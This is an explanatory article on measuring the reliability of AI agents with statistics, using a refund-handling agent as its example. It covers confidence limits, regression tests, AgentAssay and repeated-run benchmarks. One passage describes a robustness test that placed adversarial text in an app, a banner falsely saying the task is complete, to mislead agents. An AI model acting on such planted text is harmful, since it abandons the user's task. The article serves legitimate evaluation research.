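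In other respects, a real page is easier to learn than the theory suggests. The lower bounds describe the hardest machine of a given size, while a refund page labels its buttons and often responds to a mistake at once. Tests based on the theory can be useful even when its assumptions fail. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues on a speed monitor and an airbag controller, in which the W-method detected more of the deliberately introduced faults than random testing, even among faults that broke the assumed limit on the number of states.

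The retailer may not need to learn the whole machine. Reading the trace is enough to tell whether the agent opened the policy before approving the refund in one run, but it is much harder to show that no run can ever skip the policy. If a secret sequence of six actions, each chosen from ten, made the page issue the refund without the policy being opened, the tester would again face a million possible combinations, as with the lock.

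Learning which steps are required lies between these two, and Gold's theorem doesn't rule it out. The tester can list every screen in one correct run and cross out any that is missing from another correct run. This never removes a required screen, provided the runs really are correct and the tester can recognize the same screen each time. The list may still include optional screens that appeared in every run, but one correct run without such a screen removes it.

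Learning from correct runs doesn't work for forbidden steps. A checker that allows extra screens, so that a loading screen doesn't fail a run, will also accept a run that opens the policy, approves the refund and then approves it again. Recording more correct runs can't reveal the mistake, because none of them contains a second approval. The checker could reject every step absent from the recorded runs, but then it would also fail a correct run because of a new, harmless pop-up.

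## What a few runs can establish statistically

Suppose the agent handles ten refund requests and an experienced employee confirms that it handled all ten correctly. The retailer can then calculate how high the agent's error rate might still be.

### When every run passes

Let p be the chance that the agent fails a run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails one run in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, so ten clean runs don't rule it out. For an agent that fails three runs in ten, the chance is only 2.8%. The 95% confidence limit is the failure rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

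(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. In its example, up to 31% of patients on the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose hearing. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the protective drug is below 31%.

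The table gives the 95% limits for the agent. The last column sets the chance of at most one failure to 5%.

| Runs | Highest failure rate if all pass | Highest failure rate if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the limit at 3/n.

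A limit of 26% means that any agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all ten runs. It doesn't mean that the agent probably fails a quarter of the time, or that its failure rate is 95% likely to be below 26%. To get a probability for the failure rate, the retailer has to say how likely it considered each rate before the runs. If it considered every rate equally likely, ten clean runs make it 95% probable that the rate is below 24%.

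Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. At the price and speed of GPT-6 Astra on low effort, 299 runs would cost about $158 and take seven and a half hours, but they would also pay out $17,940 in refunds.

### When the limit does not apply

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on a live record or within one session can influence one another. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments in a web browser, notes that a browser agent keeps its earlier actions in its context and tends to repeat them, so its trials depend on each other more than a person's do. Ten refunds done in one session may therefore count as only one run, which would give a limit of 95%.

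The choice of tasks matters as well. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variation between attempts at one task from the differences between tasks. If a tester draws M tasks at random and runs each N times, the variance of the average pass rate is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M.

Here ρ is the agent's chance of passing a particular task, E is the average over all tasks, and τ² is the variance of ρ across tasks. Running each task more times reduces only the second term.

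For example, suppose the agent handles ordinary requests correctly but always mishandles the one request in ten where a supervisor has left an important note. Its true pass rate is 90%, and repeating a request never changes the result. A hundred runs on a hundred different requests measure the pass rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A hundred runs on ten requests have a standard error of 9.5 points, the same as running each request once. There is also a 35% chance that none of the ten requests has such a note. The retailer would then see a hundred successful runs and calculate an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate of an agent that fails 10% of requests. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

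Conditions must stay the same too. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at the other. Ten refunds on a quiet morning are weak evidence of how an agent will do during a holiday sale, when pages load slowly and customers have several orders open.

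The limit covers only failures that the checker detects. If the checker misses half of all wrong runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 52% after ten clean results.

### One failure in a million

The number of clean runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs and would mean paying about $180,000 in refunds. For one in a million, it takes about three million clean runs. At 90 seconds and $0.53 each, running them one after another would take eight and a half years and cost about $1.6 million before any refunds.

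Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airplanes have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and they add that a changing rate would require even more testing.

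Fixing each failure as it appears does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. By the 40th failure of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing had taken 22 times as long as the system could then run, on average, without failing. By the 130th, it had taken 70 times as long. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. If one of the retailer's ten runs fails and the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, it can't simply add the nine earlier passes to the new version's record.

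These limits apply to black-box testing. Butler and Finelli considered mathematical proof of correctness as an alternative, but concluded that experiments couldn't establish whether it works better at such high reliability. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even intensive and expensive analyses of accident risk are often wrong.

### Detecting a drop from 90% to 80%

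The retailer also needs to know whether a new version of the agent is worse than the old one. Software engineers call such a decline a *regression*. Suppose the old version passes 90% of runs and the new one 80%. The retailer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

If it already knows the old rate from thousands of checked refunds, it needs to test only the new version. The standard formula, with p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, is

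n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 102.

The values 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates.

If the old rate is unknown, both measurements are uncertain. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses this formula for the number of runs of each version:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 215.

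The two versions together need 430 runs, about four times as many as with a known baseline. Those runs could pay out as much as $25,800. With only ten runs of each version, the worse one has a 38% chance of doing at least as well as the better one.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the drop in success rate. Detecting a drop from 90% to 50% takes about 20 runs per version, while detecting one from 90% to 85% takes about 750. Too few runs can also cause a test to miss a real pattern. One measurement in *CogArena* has only six trials, but it would need about fifty to distinguish a preference shown 68% of the time from chance.

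Averaging over many tasks makes smaller changes detectable, but each repetition then means running all of those tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete passes through a test set for each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the change and the median variation in the study's experiments.

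### AgentAssay and its three verdicts

AgentAssay is an open-source framework, released in March 2026, for finding regressions in AI agents with fewer runs. Its basic test compares an agent's pass rate with a required minimum. It calculates a 95% confidence interval around the observed pass rate, using a method called the Wilson interval, and returns one of three verdicts:

- *Pass*, if the whole interval is at or above the minimum.
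- *Fail*, if the whole interval is below it.
- *Inconclusive*, if the interval includes values on both sides.

In Bhardwaj's example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the confidence interval starts at 79%, and after 100 it starts at 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes the test.

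An agent can't pass at this minimum with only ten runs, because the interval starts at 72% even if all ten are correct. Seven to ten correct runs give an inconclusive verdict, and six or fewer give a fail. To pass, the agent needs 22 runs, all correct. AgentAssay lets a team deploy an agent automatically after a pass, blocks it after a fail, and refers an inconclusive result to a person, so with ten runs the retailer's agent would either be blocked or need human review.

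AgentAssay uses a different rule to compare two versions. It reports a regression only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. Bhardwaj states that with 215 runs per version, this rule detects a true drop of ten points at least 90% of the time. That can't be right if the minimum is also ten points, because chance makes the observed drop smaller than the true one about half the time, and the rule then misses the regression. A tester who wants to catch a ten-point drop reliably has to choose a smaller minimum.

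### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Testers can save runs by checking results as they arrive and stopping early, but they need a method designed for this. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop. For example, a tester who keeps going until ten runs in a row have passed will eventually see such a streak from almost any agent. An agent that fails 10% of the time will produce one after about 19 runs on average.

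AgentAssay uses the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test keeps a running total of how strongly the results favor one hypothesis over another, and stops when the total reaches either of two boundaries. For pass rates of 90% and 80%, each run changes the total as follows:

- A passing run adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118.
- A failing run adds ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693.

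With the same error rates as before, the test accepts the agent when the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.251, and rejects it when the total rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.890. Here is a sequence in which the agent fails its 5th and 12th runs:

| Runs | Results | Total afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | All pass | −0.471 |
| 5 | Fails | 0.222 |
| 6–11 | All pass | −0.485 |
| 12 | Fails | 0.208 |
| 13–32 | All pass | −2.147 |
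| 33 | Passes | −2.265: accept |

In this test, each failure offsets about six passes. An agent that never failed would be accepted after 20 runs, and one that failed its first five runs would be rejected after the fifth. The test reached a verdict after 33 runs, so the 30-run cap that Bhardwaj recommends for routine software releases would have stopped it too early.

By Wald's formulas, the test needs an average of about 54 runs whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as the fixed test with a known baseline. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% case, but the formula in the same paper gives 54. An agent with a true rate near 85% needs the most runs, about 80 on average, because its results don't clearly favor either hypothesis.

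The sequential test still assumes independent runs under fixed conditions. Bhardwaj notes that some AI providers store their responses and reuse them for identical requests, which makes runs look more consistent than they are. A provider may also update its model during a test.

AgentAssay can also begin with evidence from an earlier version of the agent, which moves the starting total toward one of the boundaries. This saves runs if the two versions behave alike. Bhardwaj calculates that if they don't, an error rate set at 5% could reach 37% in the worst case.

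*PACE* (2026) offers another way to stop early when comparing two versions. Both attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only those on which one succeeds and the other fails. For each of these tasks, an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 bets a fixed share of the money, at even odds, that the new version is the one that succeeds. If the new version is no better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however many tasks are run. So a tester can adopt the new version as soon as the gambler reaches $20. A gambler who bets half the money each time reaches $20 after eight wins in a row.

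Comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks takes few runs only if their results often differ. If exactly one version succeeds on one task in ten, and it is the same version each time, it takes about 80 tasks, or 160 runs, for that version to win eight times. Both versions also have to start each task from the same state, which is difficult on a production interface.

### Fingerprints of behavior

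A pass or fail verdict uses very little of the information in a trace, so AgentAssay also summarizes each trace as a *behavioral fingerprint* of 14 numbers. These include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and how much the run cost.

The framework compares the average fingerprints of two versions with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the ordinary comparison of two averages to several measurements at once:

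T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] · dᵀS⁻¹d.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the two average fingerprints, and S describes how the measurements normally vary together. AgentAssay first reduces the 14 numbers to the few combinations that account for most of the variation.

Suppose we measure only the number of steps, and the old refund agent takes nine on average while the new one takes twelve, with a standard deviation of one step for each. Ten runs of each version give T² = 5 × 3² = 45, far above the critical value of about 4.4. Ten runs are plenty to detect this change, but they would be too few to learn much about a ten-point drop in the pass rate.

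But the test shows only that the agent behaves differently. The three extra steps might be a useful check of the customer's history, or the agent might be getting lost in a menu. A version that stops opening the policy page would take fewer steps and cost less but behave worse. An agent that approves $600 instead of $60 may have almost the same fingerprint as before. Someone still has to read the traces or check the results to decide whether a change is harmful.

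AgentAssay also uses fingerprints to choose the number of runs. It starts with about ten calibration runs and recommends fewer additional runs if their fingerprints vary little. Bhardwaj expects a stable agent to need 15 to 25 runs instead of 100. This may be enough to detect a change in behavior, but 15 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 18%, and 25 can't rule out one as high as 11%. An agent can be very consistent and still fail on a rare kind of request.

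### Reusing recorded traces

Some checks need no new runs. If the retailer adds a rule that the agent must open the policy before approving a refund, it can search last month's traces for violations without using model time or paying out refunds. Any violation it finds is real. AgentAssay can also use stored traces to identify which tools the agent has used, or to compare runs whose inputs differ in a known way. For instance, changing the order of the documents an agent receives shouldn't change the facts in its answer.

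Stored traces alone aren't enough for regression testing, according to Bhardwaj, because old traces can't show how a new version behaves. They can serve as the baseline, though, if they come from the same kinds of requests and the same conditions as the live runs. Then only the new version needs live runs, which at 215 runs per version reduces the number of live runs from 430 to 215.

### What the 7,605 trials tested

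Bhardwaj reports 7,605 trials with five AI models, at a total cost of $227. The agents worked on three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. Of these trials, 5,250 measured how the models' use of tokens (the pieces of text they process), costs and response times varied. A further experiment compared the testing methods, using four of the models:

| Method | Average trials | Average cost | Reported detection power |
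|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, with stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj concludes that the sequential test needs 78% fewer trials, that fingerprints detect changes that pass rates miss, and that stored traces reduce the cost to zero. The experiment supports these claims much less strongly than the table suggests.

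Every trial in it passed, and Bhardwaj had not deliberately made any agent worse. The two methods that use pass rates score 0% because there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. The 86% can't be the chance of catching a faulty agent, because without a known change, there is no way to tell a correct detection from a false alarm. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

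The 78% saving also comes from an easy case, since a sequential test stops quickly when every run passes. With the settings in the worked example, an agent with an actual pass rate of 90% would need 54 runs on average, not 22. The full system's cost of zero applies only to checks on existing traces. Bhardwaj says that testing a new version needs live runs, so it can't be free.

The reported figures are inconsistent too. The text gives the power of fingerprints as 79% in one place and 86% in another, and the power of the full system as both 94% and 98%. The experiment includes 250 repetitions of the 100-trial method, which would require 25,000 separate trials, more than three times the reported total. Either the repetitions shared trials or the total omits many of them.

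In every scenario, the agents used software tools directly instead of operating software through a screen. In the measurements of cost and speed, each model averaged between 106 and 561 tokens and between 0.6 and 13 seconds per trial. A single short computer-use task with GPT-6 Astra costs $0.53, nearly twice as much as a set of 100 trials in Bhardwaj's comparison. Bhardwaj also lists agents that take hundreds of steps among the cases the study didn't cover.

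AgentAssay's product page advertises "Same confidence. 83% less cost." The 83% matches the page's example of running 17 trials instead of 100. If every run passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% after 17 trials, compared with 3% after 100 (both at 95% confidence).

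## Experiments that repeat the same task

When researchers can reset the software, they can give an agent the same task ten or twenty times. These experiments show that an agent often fails at a task it has already completed, and that its average score can hide this.

### What an average hides

Researchers use two scores for repeated runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ and its runs are independent, then for that task

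pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and pass^k = ρᵏ.

The table compares three invented agents with the same average success.

| Chance of success on each task | Average success | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 40% on the other half | 70% | 53% | 89% |
| 70% on every task | 70% | 34% | 97% |
| 100% on seven tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

For the agent in the top row, pass^3 is (1³ + 0.4³)/2 = 53%. If an agent fails only on one kind of refund request, the retailer's staff can take over those requests, but if it fails three times in ten on every kind, someone has to check every refund.

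pass@k suits work in which retries are harmless and a correct result is easy to recognize, such as writing a program that comes with tests. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a gap between average success and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can find but doesn't produce consistently. Further training might make those solutions more frequent, although the gap doesn't predict by how much. For refunds pass^k is the relevant score, since a second attempt may pay the customer twice.

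To estimate either score from n runs with c successes, researchers count groups of k runs. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten possible sets of three runs, and four of those sets contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

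*ComponentBench* (2026) gives a real example of a misleading average. GPT-5 mini, working only from what was on the screen, attempted 278 tasks twice and passed 52.5% in each run. But the result changed on 48 tasks (17.3%), with 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The agent passed both attempts on only about 44% of the tasks.

### Ten attempts at each OSWorld task

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, a computer-use agent, with GPT-5 ten times on each task in the original OSWorld. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, its results were mixed, so a single run could have either succeeded or failed.

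They then looked for the causes by changing one thing at a time and comparing results on the same tasks, usually with three runs per task. Comparing task by task keeps differences in difficulty from obscuring the effect of a change. They used two statistical tests.

*McNemar's test* counts the tasks that the agent passes in every run under one setting but not under the other. If b tasks become consistently successful after a change and c tasks stop being so, the test calculates

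χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For example, 30 gains and 10 losses give a value of 10, which is clear evidence of improvement. With 110 gains and 90 losses, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the value is only 2, so chance could easily explain it.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* compares the number of successes on each task and ranks the changes by size. It can detect partial progress that McNemar's test ignores, such as a task that goes from one success in three runs to two.

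### Why removing randomness was not enough

A language model normally chooses each piece of its output at random, favoring the more probable ones. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most probable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used this setting with three small open models and prevented the server's other work from affecting the calculations. In a further experiment, each model first wrote a plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, then followed the same plan in every run. Each cell gives average success, then pass^3.

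| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 and fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Temperature 0 made OpenCUA and UI-TARS significantly more reliable and Qwen significantly less reliable. If nothing had varied between runs, each task would have succeeded in every run or in none, and the two numbers in each cell would be equal. The gap that remains at temperature 0 must come mostly from the computer and its applications. A menu that opens slightly later produces a different screenshot, which can lead even a deterministic model to take a different action.

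Repeating an action exactly also doesn't make it correct. Suppose the model gives the right button a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. With ordinary sampling, it clicks the right button in four runs out of ten, but at temperature 0 it clicks the wrong one every time. If the probabilities are reversed, it always clicks the right one, so temperature 0 can help one model and harm another. A fixed plan has the same weakness, because the model will follow a bad plan every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness also helps an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from what it expected.

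The experiment doesn't show how temperature 0 would affect a stronger agent. The researchers couldn't test it on GPT-5 because the developer doesn't let users change that model's temperature.

They also tested the opposite change, adding variation without altering the task. They replaced the wallpaper and icons, resized the cursor, moved the dock and changed the time zone, but did not change the applications. With one run on the usual desktop and two on altered ones, pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a significant drop. It fell from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, which could be chance, and hardly changed for Kimi K2.5.

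### Clearer instructions and feedback

Changing what the agent knew about the task had larger effects. The table again gives average success, then pass^3.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
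| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |
| Clarified instruction and a plan refined twice | 72.5%, 65.1% | 73.0%, 66.2% | 56.3%, 42.4% |

GPT-5 consistently solved a net 48 more tasks when the instructions were clarified. One original instruction was "Make Times New Roman the default Font." An agent could reasonably change the default for the open document or for all future documents, but only the latter passed. If an agent chooses differently from run to run, its results will vary even if it carries out both choices perfectly, and a clearer instruction removes that source of variation.

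GPT-5 also had an advantage over ordinary users when it wrote the clarifications, because it had read the checker's code. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 clarifications by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and 5 had made it trivial. Some clarifications adapted the task to a faulty checker. One original instruction asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepted only three. The clarified version asked for three, and the number of successful runs rose from zero to three out of three. Some of the measured unreliability therefore came from false fails.

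Explanations given after a failure have the same problem. When asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off dimming, but the checker tested a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. A simulated user, played by an AI model with access to the checker's requirements, told Claude the name of that setting and the required value, and Claude passed on the retry. The retailer can't offer such feedback unless someone notices that the refund is wrong, and by then the agent may already have paid it.

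Plans based on earlier runs had mixed effects. An AI model compared successful and failed traces, wrote plans for the next runs, and revised them after seeing the results. With clarified instructions as the baseline, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's fell to 63.2% after the first round of plans and recovered to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects the model comparing the traces couldn't see. The method also required knowing for certain which earlier runs had succeeded.

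The retailer can still apply the lesson about instructions without running any tests. "Refund the customer" doesn't specify whether to include shipping or whether to send a reply. Specifying both removes two reasons why runs that look correct might end differently.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

Success in every run is only one meaning of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their twelve measures cover four dimensions:

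- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs.
- *Robustness*: whether the agent copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

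For a task with observed success rate p, the consistency of results is (2p − 1)². An agent that handles a refund correctly in three runs out of five scores only 0.04, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The measure is designed to separate consistency from ability, so a high score is not by itself a reason to trust an agent. It also somewhat overstates consistency when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

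Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. The models used software tools instead of operating a screen, which is what a computer-use agent does.

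Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models judged their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules. Most models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Consistency remained low. Models tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

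Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to do a task. Another possible explanation is their formula, which can give a weak model a high consistency score if it fails the same tasks every time. They also corrected an error in how an early version of their paper calculated this score.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would need no separate measurement of reliability, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The two test sets, each run with one harness, are too narrow to show how reliability and capability are related in general.

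### Results from the second half of 2026

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of their successors are much more consistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. The agents used software tools and talked to a simulated customer. Every run began from the same records in its own isolated session.

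| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 | Same result in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 have nearly the same average success rate, but Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on almost twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 did. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but is far more consistent. Kimi K3 completed almost every task at least once, but few of them in every run. A retailer choosing by average success would pick GPT-5.4 over Astra and get an agent whose mistakes are harder to anticipate.

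The figures for success in all 20 runs come from the paper's counts of tasks. Its published pass^20 is higher for most models because Li and colleagues raised each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 36% instead of zero. For GPT-5.4, the published figure is 30.6%, while the counts give 25.2%. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, which worded its replies differently each time.

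GPT-6 Astra at low effort was even more consistent on screen-based tasks. In the five runs per short OSWorld task by Aggarwal and colleagues, described earlier, it had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 84%. The faster testing software, which takes screenshots more quickly, made the results less consistent, raising pass@5 to 90% but lowering pass^5 to 80%.

This is a large improvement on the 36% that Agent S3 achieved over ten runs, but the new model may not account for all of it. Aggarwal and colleagues used fewer runs and a different harness, and excluded tasks that depend on live websites. Even five successes in five runs of a task are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the 95% limit used earlier.

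An agent can be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, so it either passed all three runs of a task or failed all three. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents didn't complete any task correctly in all three runs.

### What repeated runs require

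Running each of 361 OSWorld tasks ten times takes 3,610 runs, and Li and colleagues' design needs 10,140 for each model. Virtual machines and isolated sessions make this many runs possible. On the retailer's live page, the refund has already been paid when the same request is run a second time, so even pass^2 has no clear meaning.

The retailer could instead give the agent ten different requests, once each. If seven succeed, the retailer has a rough estimate of the average success rate but can't tell whether the agent always fails on three of the requests or has a 70% chance of success on each of the ten. Three runs of one request also can't provide an estimate of pass^10, because the formula needs at least ten runs. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. At that rate, the agent would succeed ten times in a row in only about one of every 20,000 sets of ten runs.

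More runs also increase the effect of the checker's errors. If a checker gives the wrong verdict in 1% of runs, a perfect agent appears to succeed in all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks, and an agent that never succeeds appears to have a pass@20 of 18%. Li and colleagues also counted server errors as failures, so a single server error could prevent an agent from succeeding in all 20 runs.

Even an accurate result applies only to the system tested. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose tying every claim of reliability to a particular model version, harness, set of tools, permissions and operating environment, and testing again after important changes. By that standard, the retailer can use Astra's OSWorld results to decide which agent to try first, but not to show that the agent will handle refunds reliably.

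## Experiments that change the interface, and what replicas leave out

The retailer can't pay the same refund twice on its live page to test whether the agent gets it right again, but it can on a replica. It can also change the replica to find out what makes the agent fail.

### What a replica makes possible

A replica can return to its starting state as often as needed. For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small apps that take all their data and appearance from text files. Every run starts from a fresh copy of those files. On a refund page built this way, pass^k would again have a clear meaning, because all k runs would start from the same state.

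Mistakes on a replica also harm no one. If the agent approves $600 instead of $60, the tester learns about the error without the retailer losing money. Ullrich and colleagues point out that researchers in healthcare and autonomous driving have long used simulators for this reason. A tester can also create confusing cases on purpose, such as a customer with two open orders for the same amount, instead of waiting for one to occur.

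With a replica, the tester also knows exactly how each run ended. OpenApps counts a run as correct only if the complete final state matches the intended one, so an agent that adds the right calendar event but deletes another one fails. The replica can also log every page it serves, which shows whether the agent opened the refund policy.

Thousands of runs then become practical. On a replica, the 299 clean runs that put the failure rate below 1% would pay out no refunds, and they would take 15 minutes with 30 copies running in parallel. Building the replica can also be cheap. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explore online shops and write working imitations of them for about $60 each, the same amount as a single refund. Each imitation took about three hours. A person then inspected it, which took an hour at first but about ten minutes once the researchers had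 turned recurring defects into automatic checks.

### Dark themes, odd fonts and German

Ullrich and colleagues used their apps to measure how much an agent depends on an app's appearance and content. The six apps are a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Seven agents attempted 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. One version was the default, three changed the appearance (a dark theme, black and white, and a hard-to-read font), and four changed the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner with a message that the task is complete).

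In more than 10,000 runs, success rates moved by more than 50% for many agents. The most striking case is Kimi-VL, a small open model, which went from 63% in one version to 4% in another. That calculation leaves out the tasks that Kimi-VL never solved in any version. Averages over all 15 tasks moved less:

| Agent | Default | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (hard-to-read font) |
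| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (hard-to-read font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German; adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |

The two strongest models' scores changed by only 6 and 13 points, and GPT-4o did slightly better in every altered version than in the default. All of these models are now old, but the cosmetic changes to OSWorld described earlier also had fairly small effects on newer models.

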